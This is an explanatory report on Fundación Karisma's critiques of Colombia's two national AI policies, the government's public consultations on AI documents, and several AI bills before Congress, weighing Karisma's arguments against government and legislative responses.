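# Fundación Karisma's positions on Colombia's national AI policy and AI bills

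## Karisma and the making of AI policy in Colombia

Fundación Karisma is a Colombian civil society organisation that works on human rights and digital technology. Its *Tecnología y Derechos Humanos Prioridades en el Plan Nacional de Desarrollo* (2022) dates its work on digital rights to 2003. Its projects cover access to knowledge and culture, civic participation, autonomy and dignity, and social inclusion. It also runs two laboratories, one on privacy and digital security (K+LAB) and one on how communities take up technology. Karisma does research, gives training and tries to influence decisions through written comments, joint letters, public hearings and litigation. Its research includes a study of how the government consulted the public on its AI strategy documents, and work since 2020 on Sisbén, the state system that sorts people into groups used to decide access to social programmes.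 Its written comments go back to at least 21 July 2014, when *Comentarios Plan Vive Digital 2* (2014) responded to the government's digital plan for 2014–2018 and objected to the use of Facebook as the channel for submissions.

Colombia has had two national AI policies, both approved by the National Council for Economic and Social Policy (CONPES), which brings together the president and the cabinet. They are the *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial* (CONPES 3975, 2019) and the *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (CONPES 4144, 2025). Karisma has criticised the way the state makes such policy, and the state has also drawn on Karisma's work. The 2025 policy cites Karisma for the estimate that about 95% of deepfakes on the internet are sexual content made without consent.

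### What each instrument can oblige the state to do

A CONPES document sets goals for the national government and divides the work among ministries and agencies. The National Planning Department (Departamento Nacional de Planeación, DNP) is the council's technical secretariat and helps draft the text. A draft does not commit the government until the council approves it, according to a footnote in the DNP's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), an August 2024 draft of the second policy.

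Approval creates only limited commitments. The council "requests" (*solicitar*) that each body carry out its tasks, and an action plan lists the responsible body, the dates and the cost. The bodies then report progress to the DNP. Internal auditors may check those reports, as those at IDEAM, the national weather and environment institute, did in *Informe de seguimiento CONPES* (2026). But in the 2019 policy, CONPES made meeting the targets depend on available funds. A CONPES document also does not by itself impose duties on private companies or, generally, give citizens a right they can enforce in court.

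Soft law is official guidance that states principles without creating enforceable duties. Colombia's main example in AI policy is the Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which the government published in March 2021. Such guidance can become binding over time, and the government repeated some of the framework's mechanisms in Decree 1263 of 2022, on public-sector digital transformation.

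A directive is an instruction from a public authority to other public bodies, and it can change what they do. For example, the Colombian state's single web portal grew out of a 2019 presidential directive. In 2025, the Procuraduría (the Inspector General's office) and the Defensoría del Pueblo (the ombudsman) issued Joint Directive 007. In its *Diagnóstico sobre la Contratación Pública de Soluciones Tecnológicas que incorporan Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), the state procurement agency, Colombia Compra Eficiente, lists the joint directive among the instruments for bringing AI into the public sector.

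In its *Comentarios* on a draft joint directive about algorithmic transparency, Fundación Karisma called the proposal complete and potentially useful, but accepted that a directive cannot produce legal effects for particular cases and has limited power to change practice. It proposed adding to the text the existing duties from the laws on transparency and on petitions to the state, so that the directive would draw on their legal force.

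An ordinary law, which Congress passes by the normal procedure, can bind companies as well as ministries, give a regulator powers and set penalties. A bill binds nobody until it becomes law. One of the AI bills is Senate bill 43 of 2025. Its stated purpose in the Gaceta del Congreso (2025), the official record of Congress, is to promote the development and implementation of AI with an ethical, inclusive and responsible approach.

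A statutory law (*ley estatutaria*) is harder to pass than an ordinary one. Congress must approve it by an absolute majority within a single legislative year, and the Constitutional Court reviews the text before the president signs it. The Constitution requires this type of law for certain matters, including the regulation of fundamental rights. Colombia's general data protection law, Law 1581 of 2012, was passed this way. The choice matters for AI because a bill may affect privacy, equality or due process, and the Court can strike down a provision if Congress uses an ordinary law to regulate the core of a fundamental right.

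### CONPES 3975: AI as an accelerator

The council approved CONPES 3975 on 8 November 2019, under President Iván Duque. The policy covered digital transformation as a whole, with AI as an accelerator, and aimed to create more social and economic value through digital technology in the public and private sectors. Its four objectives were to lower the barriers to adopting technology, create conditions for digital innovation, train people, and prepare the country for the changes that AI would bring. The estimated cost was 121,619 million pesos, which was about US$35 million according to Convergencia Latina's *Policy for Digital Transformation and Artificial Intelligence contemplates actions until 2022* (2019).

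The council argued for acting on AI mainly on economic grounds. It cited an estimate that AI could add at least 4.5% a year to Colombia's gross domestic product over ten years, and an automation readiness index in which the country ranked 19th of 25. It also noted that Colombia had committed to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in May 2019 but had not yet put them into practice.

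That reasoning led to fourteen principles for AI, four of which have "market" in their titles. Colombia would become a laboratory for its own AI market, and the state would become one of the large users of the technology. Any regulation affecting AI would have to come with evidence that intervention was necessary. Developers would face fewer unjustified barriers to data, while data protection rules would guarantee citizens' rights "within a risk management framework". The ethics principle covers justice, non-discrimination, transparency, privacy and human rights. Under it, the private sector and scientific and academic experts should help build the ethical rules, but it does not mention civil society organisations.

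The "enabling conditions" for AI were a list of twenty actions, most of them due between 2020 and 2022. Several produced, or were meant to produce, the documents and bodies that Karisma later examined:

- **Ethical framework.** The Ministry of Information and Communications Technologies (MinTIC) and the Presidency had until November 2020 to design a framework for AI systems in the country. It had to follow the OECD principles and come with specific mechanisms for applying each of its own. The government published it four months after that date.
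- **Regulatory sandboxes.** The Presidency was to help supervisory authorities set up controlled settings in which firms can test AI products under a regulator's eye. The deadline was December 2022.
- **International AI council.** Foreign experts were to advise the government from within the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a body allied with the World Economic Forum. The Presidency had to arrange this by October 2020.
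- **Data infrastructure.** MinTIC and the Presidency were to carry out an earlier policy on big data (CONPES 3920 of 2018), with emphasis on the use of public-sector data and on a data market. MinTIC was also to work with the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce (SIC), the data protection authority for the private sector, on rules for data trusts, which are arrangements for sharing data under common management.

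Other actions dealt with inclusion standards, cybersecurity, the labour market and training. Under one, MinTIC was to try out AI in public services and government decision-making. Under another, the DNP was to report on regulation that might hold back the AI market, including the data protection regime. None of the twenty actions required a public body to assess a system's effect on people's rights before using it, or gave a person affected by an automated decision a way to complain. The council recognised that AI could deepen inequality, but left most of the response to the ethical framework, which is soft law.

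No known comment by Karisma addresses the 2019 text itself; its later work treats CONPES 3975 as the root of the documents it criticises.

### CONPES 4144: a policy for AI alone

President Gustavo Petro's government issued the second policy on 14 February 2025, after a consultation for which Fundación Karisma and other organisations had requested more time. It covers only AI and has 106 actions to 2030. It aims to build the capacity to research, develop, adopt and use AI ethically and sustainably, in order to drive social and economic change.

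In its diagnosis, CONPES describes the previous policy as a real advance, but one that ended in 2022 and had not dealt with models of AI governance. It finds Colombia weak in most of what AI requires. The country ranked 48th of 62 in one global index of AI capacity and fifth of twelve in a Latin American one, where it scored 73 out of 100 for governance but only 35 for research, development and adoption. About 64% of households had internet access, but only 36.5% of households with Indigenous members did.

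According to the diagnosis, the ethical framework also predates the surge in generative AI, and the country had no tools to encourage, verify or measure its application. Coordination depended on informal bodies, such as an inter-agency AI working group created in 2023, with no legal instrument defining their powers and no clear role for civil society. At least seven AI bills had entered Congress in the 2023–2024 session, which the council saw as a sign of a lack of consensus on priorities.

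The text goes much further on rights than its predecessor. The council warns that unrepresentative data can lead to discriminatory decisions, and that people may be unable to check or explain how some systems reach a result. It describes Law 1581 as robust for its time but doubts its assumption that people play an active part in how others handle their data, since many have little information or control. When a system processes data without human intervention, it may also be unclear who authorised the processing and who is responsible for any harm.

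The action plan has six areas of work: ethics and governance; data and infrastructure; research and innovation; skills; risk mitigation; and use and adoption. CONPES estimated the cost at 479,273 million pesos, divided as follows. The percentages are the author's calculation.

| Objective | Cost (million pesos) | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ethics and governance | 634 | 0.1% |
| Data and infrastructure | 284,148 | 59.3% |
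| Research, development and innovation | 11,160 | 2.3% |
| Skills and digital talent | 18,522 | 3.9% |
| Risk mitigation | 7,759 | 1.6% |
| Use and adoption | 157,050 | 32.8% |

Governance and risk mitigation together receive less than 2% of the plan's money. Guidelines cost far less than computing centres, so this small share is weaker evidence of low priority than it looks, but it does show how little the plan sets aside for staff or systems that could check compliance.

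The Presidency's central governance task was to define and start a governance model during 2025, then give it legal form. Civil society, companies, universities and local governments were to take part. The model had to include ways to monitor the policy's ethical impact and its effect on fundamental rights. The Ministry of Science was to create an advisory council of experts, also in 2025. The Presidency also had to draw up or adopt "regulations, ethical guidelines or codes of good practice" for national public bodies, a wording that lets it choose between binding rules and soft law.

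Most of the measures on risk are studies, guidance and awareness campaigns. The SIC was to compare data protection rules abroad and recommend updates to Colombia's, then publish a yearly report from 2026 on how AI affects privacy. Because that report relies on security incidents recorded in a register of databases, it may miss harm that involves no breach, such as an unfair classification by a secure system. Other bodies were to work on risks to ethnic groups and LGBTIQ+ people, gender-based violence through deepfakes, and the reporting of AI security incidents.

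Ministries could begin building AI tools for health, justice and energy in 2025, but the Presidency's guidelines on safe and responsible use in public bodies were not due to start until 2027. The ethical rules planned for 2025 could have filled part of that gap if they arrived on time.

As of early December 2026, there is no known amendment to CONPES 4144 and no known progress report on the policy as a whole. The DNP must compile and publish the results that agencies submit every six months, and three reporting dates have passed. *Café charlado* (2026), a March flyer from ESAP, the state school of public administration, still mentions institutional gaps in coordinating the policy. This is thin evidence, but it is consistent with a governance model that was late or incomplete.

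Some agencies do use the policy. UARIV (2026), the state unit for victims of the armed conflict, uses it as a reference for a yearly check on its own use of AI. The procurement agency's July 2026 study matches a task assigned to it in the plan, which was to produce legal guidelines on buying technology that incorporates AI. In November the agency had a draft guide on using AI in state contracting, according to El Espectador's *Gobierno busca integrar la IA a la contratación estatal* (2026).

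By then the government had changed. President Abelardo de la Espriella announced in September 2026 that AI would become state policy (Radio Santa Fe, *De La Espriella proyecta convertir a Colombia en el primer país*, 2026), and named David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nu, as his main unpaid adviser on AI. One aim was a "smaller, efficient and modern" state, according to Murcia's *David Vélez será asesor ad honorem del Gobierno para impulsar la IA* (2026). The 2025 policy formally remains in place because an announcement does not replace a CONPES document, but its tasks depend on ministries that now answer to a president with his own plans.

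## Karisma's case for public participation in national AI policy

Much of Karisma's criticism of Colombian AI policy is about how public bodies consult people before adopting a document. The most detailed evidence comes from a study that Lucía Camacho Gutiérrez (2022) wrote for the organisation. International rankings had praised Colombia for its AI policies, but none measured citizens' part in writing those policies. Camacho Gutiérrez compared the consultation on each of seven documents that followed from CONPES 3975 with the government's own guide. She also held twelve interviews with people who had taken part in the process or had an interest in it.

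### The 2017 guide and the seven documents

The DNP and MinTIC wrote the guide in 2017. Three years earlier, CONPES had found that public bodies often did little more than invite written comments by a certain date. The guide divides a consultation into three phases:

- **Planning.** The public body defines the problem, identifies the groups with an interest in it, and chooses a method, channels and a timetable.
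- **Consultation.** It publishes the material, encourages people to take part and collects their views.
- **Analysis and reply.** It publishes and answers the comments, uses them to find strengths and weaknesses in the draft, and evaluates the exercise. It may answer comments in groups.

Camacho Gutiérrez found that practice varied widely, even within the Presidency. The table gives the status of each document at the time of the study.

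| Document | Lead body | Status | Dates published for comments | Written replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical framework | Presidency | Published | Yes, but changed along the way | Yes |
| AI task force | Presidency | Published | None | No |
| Model for regulatory sandboxes | Presidency | Draft | None | Yes |
| International AI council | Presidency | Draft | None | Yes |
| Governance of data infrastructure | Presidency | Draft | Closing date only | No |
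| Digital transformation framework | MinTIC | Published | Opening date only | No |
| Privacy sandbox for AI projects | SIC and a presidential adviser's office | Published | Opening and closing dates | Yes |

No public body published a work agenda for any of the seven, so people could not see what would happen after a call closed. The calls were also not posted on SUCOP, the portal where public bodies were supposed to bring their consultations together. A search there for four terms, including "artificial intelligence" and "sandbox", returned no results. People had to find the drafts on separate agencies' websites. For two of the drafts, the publicity on Twitter came from one senior official's personal account.

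Most of the drafts gave little explanation of why Colombia needed them. They cited CONPES 3975, the national development plan or the data protection law instead of setting out the local problem, the alternatives or the possible side effects.

The SIC did better with its privacy sandbox. It reported 17 submissions, sorted the participants by sector, and gave the share of comments on each subject. It also ran workshops with a survey and committed to specific improvements in the text. Seventeen submissions are easier to sort than several hundred, but the SIC showed that an agency could follow much of the guide even for a soft law document.

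### The consultation on the ethical framework

The Presidency accepted comments on the first draft of the ethical framework from 20 August to 7 October 2020 and received at least 273 from public bodies, companies, universities, civil society and individuals. The consultation also included six technical round tables. Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center convened one, attended by more than 25 experts, and produced a detailed summary in English. For the other five, the government published short minutes and no attendance figures.

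Officials replied to the written comments in a spreadsheet that mixed them with comments on the regulatory sandbox model. They defended the draft, thanked commenters, and accepted or rejected suggestions. They did not publish an overall analysis of the comments, group them by type of participant, or say which ones had led to changes in the next version.

The Ministry of Science opened a consultation on a second version in June 2021, and the final text came out in October. The changes were hard to follow because the three versions that Camacho Gutiérrez traced were on three different websites, with no record of what had changed between them. Later versions left out the first draft's section on why the country needed an ethical framework.

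The study establishes that the government gave participants no practical way to find out whether their comments had any effect. It leaves open whether they did, which future research would have to determine by matching each change in the text with the comments received.

### What the interviewees said

All the interviewees except the public officials felt a call for written comments was not real participation. One said "an Excel file is not dialogue", and another said officials asked for comments and then explained why they would not use them. Only one of the twelve interviewees had attended a round table on the ethical framework, by closed invitation. Several complained that civil society and industry each talked only among themselves.

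Another complaint was that the documents referred to Colombia but did not address its circumstances, such as unequal access to the internet and education. A written comment on the ethical framework made the related point that a single consultant had drafted it, supervised by officials and commissioned by an international financial institution.

Academics in particular were unsure of the drafts' legal status and could not tell whether a document created new duties, or for whom. Private-sector interviewees said the ethical framework had not been a concern in their work with public bodies, partly because they did not understand what the government wanted from it. People from all sectors also criticised files that were hard to search or copy from, which is a bigger obstacle for people with disabilities.

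Twelve interviews cannot show how common these views were among the people who commented, and only one government body was interviewed. Karisma was also not a neutral observer, since it had taken part in the consultations, and it acknowledges in the study that its own impression was close to that of the interviewees. The findings on dates, portals and replies are stronger because they rest on public records and official answers to information requests.

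Under the recommendations, public bodies should find out what prevents them from following the guide, train their officials to use it, and explain why each AI document is necessary. They should also report what happened to unfinished drafts and what they plan next. Camacho Gutiérrez pointed them to the DNP for practical help because she considered its consultations on CONPES documents a useful example. When the DNP prepared CONPES 4023, the 2021 policy on economic recovery, it involved people from the start, including in defining the problem, and wrote up the lessons.

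### Independent research and Botero's column

Flórez Rojas (2023) reached similar conclusions about the ethical framework in the academic paper *Pensamiento de diseño y marcos éticos para la Inteligencia Artificial*, which compared how Colombia and Canada made AI policy. Colombian comment periods lasted roughly 14 to 18 working days. The minutes of private meetings did not identify the organisations present or their contributions, and the published spreadsheet did not rank or count the concerns raised. The Colombian documents cited foreign universities as guides but left out several Colombian AI research centres.

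Canada's binding directive on automated decisions, which took effect in April 2020, began as a white paper that officials wrote openly with experts from universities, civil society and government. They held a workshop with more than 100 participants, set up a legal working group and changed the text in response to its comments. Colombia's government issued about 16 documents in five years and, by Flórez Rojas's count, opened four of them for comment. Small organisations can struggle even to decide which of so many documents deserve their time.

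The comparison is limited because officials have more reason to negotiate the wording of a binding directive than that of ethical principles. Flórez Rojas also relied largely on the same public record as Karisma, so their agreement confirms Karisma's reading of it more than it adds separate evidence. Neither work tests whether wider participation led to better policy.

Carolina Botero, a reviewer of Karisma's 2022 study, criticized two governments' handling of AI policy in a column for the newspaper El Espectador. According to Infojustice's English summary, she wrote that the Duque government had neither evaluated the impact of its AI policies nor gathered the opinions of local actors. She considered the lack of participation the most important problem. She added that the Petro government had made no progress and seemed to want to start from scratch.

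The point about evaluation has held up, since CONPES made a similar admission about the ethical framework in its 2025 policy. The claim about local opinions is too strong if taken literally, since Colombian companies, universities and organisations sent some of the 273 comments. It is easier to defend if it means that the government did not show what it had done with those opinions.

### The government's side

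The government opened its main AI drafts to comment, and Flórez Rojas accepts that it thereby met its legal obligations to publish drafts, receive observations and reply. It answered comments in writing in four cases, and the consultation on the ethical framework also included round tables.

The government's legal position is also stronger than some of the criticism suggests. Colombian law requires public bodies to publish draft regulations, explain them and receive comments, with few exceptions. Documents such as the ethical framework or a CONPES policy do not take the form of ordinary regulations, so the same minimum standards are difficult to enforce for them. The 2017 guide is itself soft law. The Presidency relied on a document's legal rank at least once, when it replied to a question about a March 2021 circular on cloud services and AI by saying that an instrument of that rank did not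 need prior publication or comments.

Camacho Gutiérrez accepted that enforcement was difficult but did not accept that this made consultation optional. CONPES documents set targets for public bodies, and citizens can demand an account of the results. The state had also consulted on AI documents without treating their legal status as an obstacle. This is a good policy argument, and the DNP's practice supports it, but it does not give an organisation a clear claim to a particular deadline or type of meeting.

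### From being heard to deciding

By 2024 Karisma was asking for more than compliance with the guide. The DNP had shared a strategy for citizen participation in the state data infrastructure, the common systems and rules that public bodies use to manage and exchange data. Fundación Karisma's *Comentarios "Estrategia de participación ciudadana"* (2024), sent on 11 July after the deadline, called the aim appropriate and the document strong in many respects, but objected to the strategy's idea of participation.

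Karisma considered the DNP's text inadequate because it referred only to people having their voice heard and making a substantial contribution. Karisma defined political participation as making power more equal between privileged and non-privileged actors in decision-making. It therefore argued that people outside government, especially in civil society and universities, should be able to decide significant aspects of data policy, and that their decisions should bind officials. Otherwise, participation would be symbolic, or "tokenism". The argument is especially strong for data policy because the state is making decisions about information that belongs to the people concerned.

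Fundación Karisma suggested methods of public participation such as participatory budgets, citizens' juries, deliberative polls, referendums and collaborative drafting. It also asked for a timetable covering each stage of policy, from design to evaluation, and for a plan to include people with disabilities. It said the process must include training in digital skills, including data protection, and that the National Planning Department (DNP) should let participants define their own interests instead of listing them in advance.

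Binding participation faces a democratic objection. Voters can hold a president responsible for a policy, but they did not choose the organisations that take part in a consultation, and better-funded groups may dominate. A citizens' jury selected by lot would reduce this problem, though someone would still have to set its question and decide how far its answer binds the state. Karisma's comments do not say which decisions should be binding or how to choose the people who make them. Karisma criticised the DNP for similar gaps, including not saying whether participation would be consultative or decisive.

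### The August 2024 draft

Less than a month later, on 6 August 2024, the DNP published the draft of what became CONPES 4144 and gave the public until 15 August to comment. The same day, nine organisations, including Karisma and the press freedom foundation FLIP, sent a joint letter with Juan David Gutiérrez, a professor at the Universidad de los Andes, asking for an extension to 28 August. They addressed it to the DNP and, as guarantors of the national policy on citizen participation, the Ministry of the Interior and the civil service department.

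The signatories argued that the government had given itself more than seven months to prepare the text, counting from the ICT minister's announcement of the work in January. Civil society organisations needed time to agree on detailed comments about personal data, the use of AI by public bodies, human rights, and regional and gender gaps. The policy was more important because Congress was considering AI bills at the same time.

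Karisma had attended a consultation session for the policy on 22 May. According to the letter, the session focused narrowly on proposals for implementation and did not allow Karisma or the other participants to raise their wider concerns. There is no known published record of the session against which to check Karisma's account.

The signatories said the comment period was less than a working week, a slight exaggeration, since there were nine days between publication and the deadline, about six of them working days. They also invoked a period of 15 calendar days that applies to draft regulations before the president signs them. A CONPES policy is not that kind of regulation, and 15 days from 6 August would have ended on 21 August, a week before the date they requested. Their case was stronger when they presented the extension as good practice. The comment period was much shorter than the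 14 to 18 working days given for earlier AI documents, according to a comparison by Flórez Rojas. The council did not approve the policy until the following February, so another 13 days would probably have caused little delay.

The request was for time to read and discuss the policy, not for a binding vote on it, which made it far more limited than the standard Karisma had set out in July. The dispute also put Karisma at odds with the DNP, whose consultations Karisma's study had recommended as an example two years before.

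There is no known public reply from the DNP to the letter and no known submission by Karisma on the draft's content, so it is unclear whether the deadline moved or what changes Karisma would have sought.

The Departamento Nacional de Planeación had already organised the draft around the six areas of work that appear in the approved policy. Four of the draft's six lines of action on risk began with the word "monitor", including those on privacy and on physical harm caused by AI systems. The draft's table of contents has no section on funding or follow-up, whereas CONPES (2025) approved a plan with costs for each objective and regular reporting. The government probably had to settle those points before approval whatever the public said. No known document links a change in the text to a particular comment, and Karisma had found the same gap in the consultation on the ethical framework.

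Some discussion of the policy continued after its approval. According to its agenda, *Retos regulatorios para la Gobernanza de la IA en Colombia* (2025), a session of the multi-stakeholder forum Mesa Multiactor Inteligencia Artificial on 21 May 2025, covered the regulatory challenges of CONPES 4144 and was to be opened by a DNP official. In a later submission on an AI bill, the Mesa reported that more than 500 people from national government, the courts, technology companies and other sectors had taken part in its work. Such a forum addresses the complaint that each sector talks only to itself. This discussion came too late to affect the text of the policy, but it could still influence how ministries carry it out.

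## Karisma's case against a single general AI law

Karisma wants binding rules on AI, but it has argued since at least 2022 that Congress should not put them all in one law. Botero (2022) argued in a November slide presentation for Karisma, *Inteligencia Artificial, retos de la regulación*, that regulation makes sense when a concrete situation calls for rules. Lawmakers would start from a subject, such as digital violence, state surveillance or the use of copyrighted works, then ask how technology in general has changed it, and only then ask what AI adds.

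Any resulting rule would have to meet the human rights standards of legality, necessity and proportionality. Under these standards, a restriction on a right must have a basis in law, be necessary for its purpose, and do no more damage than that purpose justifies. Botero used facial recognition to show why the use matters more than the tool. It can help people prove their identity in online commerce, but its use to watch public spaces had led to calls for a moratorium. She wanted public officials to follow the precautionary principle and avoid harm, instead of the start-up maxim that it is better to ask forgiveness than permission.

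### The intervention on bill 200

A year later Karisma applied this approach to bill 200 of 2023, a statutory bill in the House of Representatives that would have defined AI and set limits on its development and use. In a 1 December 2023 intervention before the House's First Committee, Fundación Karisma (2023) called the bill unviable and possibly counterproductive. It was concerned that the public would wrongly think the law had dealt with the risks, when in practice the state could not enforce it. Karisma did welcome the bill's algorithmic audits and its assessments of risk and human rights impact.

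Karisma thought the bill's basic weakness was perhaps the way its sponsors had drafted it. They wrote the text without first listening to universities, industry, civil society and the public bodies that would apply the law. Karisma considered this omission especially serious for a statutory law and traced the bill's other faults to it.

The first of those faults was the definition of AI, which Karisma said was broad enough to include a pocket calculator. It made the same complaint about every Colombian AI bill it had seen. Karisma argued that one bill could not properly regulate everything called AI, because the term covers content recommendation, crime prediction, the route planning used by Uber and the delivery company Rappi, the classification of households in Sisbén, and image generators, each with its own risks. A better definition would not solve the problem, because experts do not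 agree on one.

Karisma went too far in saying that "AI" belongs more to marketing and the press than to computer science, since the term has named a research field for decades. Its objection to a single general law still holds, because the field's name does not identify one technique or one kind of harm. Botero's own slides described AI as imitating the human mind's ability to solve problems and make decisions, which is hardly narrower than the definitions Karisma criticised. Such a broad definition is good enough for a talk, but a company facing a fine needs to know whether the law applies to its software.

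Fundación Karisma also objected that the sponsors had relied heavily on rules from countries with a different role in the AI industry. It considered risk categories and the emphasis on human rights a good starting point. But Colombia mostly buys AI developed abroad, and supplies the industry with low-paid, insecure labour through outsourced data labelling and content moderation. Karisma therefore argued that a Colombian law would have to protect people from foreign systems trained on unrepresentative data and secure decent conditions for these workers. It thought the most pressing dangers in Colombia were economic insecurity, excessive punishment and inequality, rather than the out-of-control AI of science fiction.

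Karisma also criticized the bill for regulating the state and private companies together, although they have different responsibilities and different power to affect people. It said the bill's purpose was ambiguous because the bill tried to promote new technology while limiting its use.

### Copyright, data protection and binding rules

Karisma's last group of arguments concerned existing laws. Text and data mining uses software to find patterns in large collections of works or data, and usually involves copying them. According to Karisma, most generative AI methods that rely on it require permission from copyright holders, and Colombian law has no clear exception. A bill meant to encourage AI development or research would leave Colombian researchers breaking the law unless Congress also changed copyright law.

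Promúsica, the association of record companies, took the opposite position at a House hearing in September 2024. It asked Congress to leave copyright exceptions out of AI legislation and to require prior permission and payment. Its speech is in the official record, Gaceta del Congreso's *Audiencia Pública número 05 de 2024* (2024).

The exception's effect on rights holders depends on who can use it. A university that analyses thousands of songs to study them does little harm to a record company, but a firm that trains a music generator on them may compete with it. Karisma's intervention mentions both AI development and research, but its list of urgent matters refers only to research. In 2022, Botero had raised the artists' side through the case of Hollie Mengert, an illustrator whose work others had imitated with AI without her permission. Karisma makes a strong case for research but has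 not said how far the exception should extend to commercial training.

Karisma questioned whether Law 1581 of 2012 was enough to protect personal data. A person may agree to the use of a photograph, but it is unclear what that consent means if a model can then produce new images the person would never have approved. Karisma also said the Procuraduría had never used its power to oversee data protection in public bodies, and wanted the law to close that gap.

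Although Karisma opposed a single general AI law, it said legislation had to go further than the non-binding ethical frameworks produced by the Duque government and UNESCO. Principles leave open questions that the courts will eventually have to decide, and Karisma wanted Congress to settle them. It believed that only a law that settled them could stay relevant as technology changed.

The last claim is doubtful. At the 2024 hearing, Lina María Duque, the head of the communications regulator, warned that a law aimed directly at a technology can soon become obsolete, because Congress amends laws more slowly than an expert authority changes its rules. Karisma's approach partly avoids this problem. A rule about who may lose a benefit and how that person can appeal need not mention any particular technique, so it would stay current longer than a detailed rule on training data.

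Instead of bill 200, Karisma proposed a forum of all interested parties that would recommend how to regulate AI. Congress would then deal with separate problems, including automated decisions by the state, surveillance and crime prediction, copyright limits on research, and automated systems that affect working conditions. Karisma did not say who would convene the forum, how long it would take, or what would protect people in the meantime.

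### The case for a general law

Representatives Alirio Uribe Muñoz and Karyme Cotes introduced a new statutory bill, number 154 of 2024. Uribe told the hearing that public bodies in Colombia were already using algorithms to make decisions, without any control. He described the bill as a framework law that would set human rights limits for everyone who produces AI. More specific rules for schools, hospitals and the military would come later, and teachers, students, doctors and patients would help write those for education and health. Some uses would be banned, some controlled and others left free.

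This is a serious answer to Karisma because it accepts the need for specific rules and disagrees about whether they should come first. If Congress regulates one use of AI at a time, people affected by uses not yet regulated have only existing general laws to protect them. New uses also appear between laws. A framework law could give people some protection immediately, though it would do less if the sector rules were never adopted.

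Uribe also answered the criticism about participation, saying that academics from several universities had helped build the bill and that it included proposals 40 members of the First Committee had made on the earlier text. Juan David Gutiérrez of the Universidad de los Andes, whose speech Gaceta del Congreso prints under another speaker's name, agreed that it corrected many faults of bill 200. A poor general bill can evidently improve through hearings, but Karisma demands that people be involved before anyone writes a draft.

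The government introduced its own general bill, number 442 of 2025, on 7 May 2025. On the cover of *Por medio del cual se regula la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (2025), Minciencias promised to strengthen science, drive innovation and guarantee fundamental rights. The bill soon lapsed. Minciencias then filed Senate bill 43, which combined more than thirteen initiatives and became number 324 in the House.

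Bill 43 sorted AI systems by the harm they could do, as the European Union's AI law does. Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos* describes these levels:

- **Prohibited, with few exceptions:** systems that manipulate people without their knowledge, social scoring of citizens, and real-time facial recognition in public places. A judge could authorise facial recognition in urgent cases, such as a search for a missing person.
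- **High risk, under strict supervision:** systems used for hiring, state subsidies, predicting reoffending, and investigations by police or prosecutors.
- **Light duties:** everything else, such as customer service chatbots, translators and recommendation systems. The main duty was to tell people that they were dealing with AI.

A new authority led by the Ministry of Science would have enforced the rules, with advice from an unpaid council of experts. The bill also covered civil and criminal liability and would have created test zones where companies and public bodies could try out AI systems. Senator Sonia Bernal, who took part in the congressional work on AI, described the aim in terms similar to Karisma's. According to the Mesa Multiactor, she wanted a law that would prevent and reduce risks so that AI never came before people's rights, conditions and future.

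### Karisma's view of the 2024 bill

Karisma's co-director Catalina Moreno spoke more favourably of bill 154 at its hearing than Karisma had of bill 200. She praised the sponsors for treating AI as a matter of fundamental rights and not only of ethics, and rejected the industry's repeated claim that regulation stifles innovation. She said regulation was necessary and that the state should begin with the AI it uses itself.

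She thought the bill's scope was too wide and said she could not tell which specific problem it was meant to solve. She also objected to basing it on levels of risk. Civil society organisations had criticised the European Union for the same choice, and she thought Colombia was repeating the mistake. This was a change of emphasis for Karisma, which had called risk categories a good starting point ten months earlier.

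Moreno did not describe how a rights-based law would work. In this report's interpretation, it would start from the effect on a person. Under a risk-based law, duties depend on the system's risk category, so someone harmed by a supposedly low-risk tool may be entitled to little more than a notice. A rights-based law could let anyone seriously affected by an automated decision ask for reasons and challenge it, whatever the system's category.

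The two approaches can be combined, and bill 154 already had an article on people affected by AI. According to Gaceta del Congreso, Gutiérrez asked for the article to clarify where people would complain and whether they would have to do so before filing a *tutela*, a constitutional action that lets a judge quickly protect a fundamental right. A badly drafted remedy could leave people worse off than they were without the law.

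### Whether better drafting would meet the objections

No known statement by Karisma addresses bill 442 or bill 43, so the comparisons with them here are the author's.

Two other bills from 2023 show that a narrower definition alone would not be enough. The law firm Pérez-Llorca (2024) quotes Senate bill 59 as defining AI as a scientific discipline concerned with creating programs that perform operations comparable to those of the human mind. Arithmetic is such an operation, so this definition would still cover a calculator. Senate bill 91 referred to technology that replicates human thought to perform tasks, learn from experience and adapt to new situations. That excludes a calculator, but it could also exclude a fixed formula that decides who receives a benefit, the kind of system Karisma most wants the state to control.

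Levels of risk deal better with the problem of a broad definition. If the strict duties apply only to listed uses, a calculator would face almost no obligations even if the definition covered it. The high-risk list in bill 43 also overlaps heavily with Karisma's list of urgent uses. In this respect the bill regulated specific uses within one text, which makes Karisma's objection to a single law much weaker.

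Risk levels create a new dispute about where each system belongs. Pablo Nieto of the Latin American Internet Association told the 2024 hearing that the risk categories in bill 154 were so broad that decisions could vary with the official in charge. Gutiérrez suggested requiring the government to specify which systems and uses were high risk. That would make the law easier to update, but it would give ministers power over how much protection people receive.

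A single law could treat the state and companies separately by giving each its own chapter. The mix of promotion and limits would be harder to remove, because support for bill 43 depended partly on it. The title of bill 442 referred to "ethical and responsible" development. By December 2025 the title of bill 43, in Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de Ponencia Positiva para primer debate* (2025), had become "ethical, responsible, competitive and innovative". The longer title moves the bill closer to the dual purpose that Karisma criticised, though it does not prove that the protections were weaker.

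Neither a general law nor sector rules automatically solve the problem of foreign technology. Moreno said that Meta, Facebook's owner, had argued that only courts in California could judge it, not the Constitutional Court. Congress can more easily place duties on whoever uses a system in Colombia, such as a police force, bank or ministry. Gutiérrez pointed out that bill 154 defined developers, providers and users but left out organisations that deploy a system. Adding them would meet part of Karisma's concern but would not help data-labelling workers.

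Sector rules also have a drawback. Moreno complained that seven AI bills were in progress, or eight counting a tax measure. Esther Montoya, the European Union's representative at the hearing, warned that parallel bills divide attention and make it harder to include everyone. A separate law for each use could add to this burden on small organisations unless a forum like the one Karisma proposed set priorities first. The Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor (2026) partly resembles such a forum, but two universities run it and Congress has no duty to follow its advice. Its coordinators sent Congress a collective submission on bill 43 in March 2026, but the submission is not evidence of Karisma's position because the coordinators signed it.

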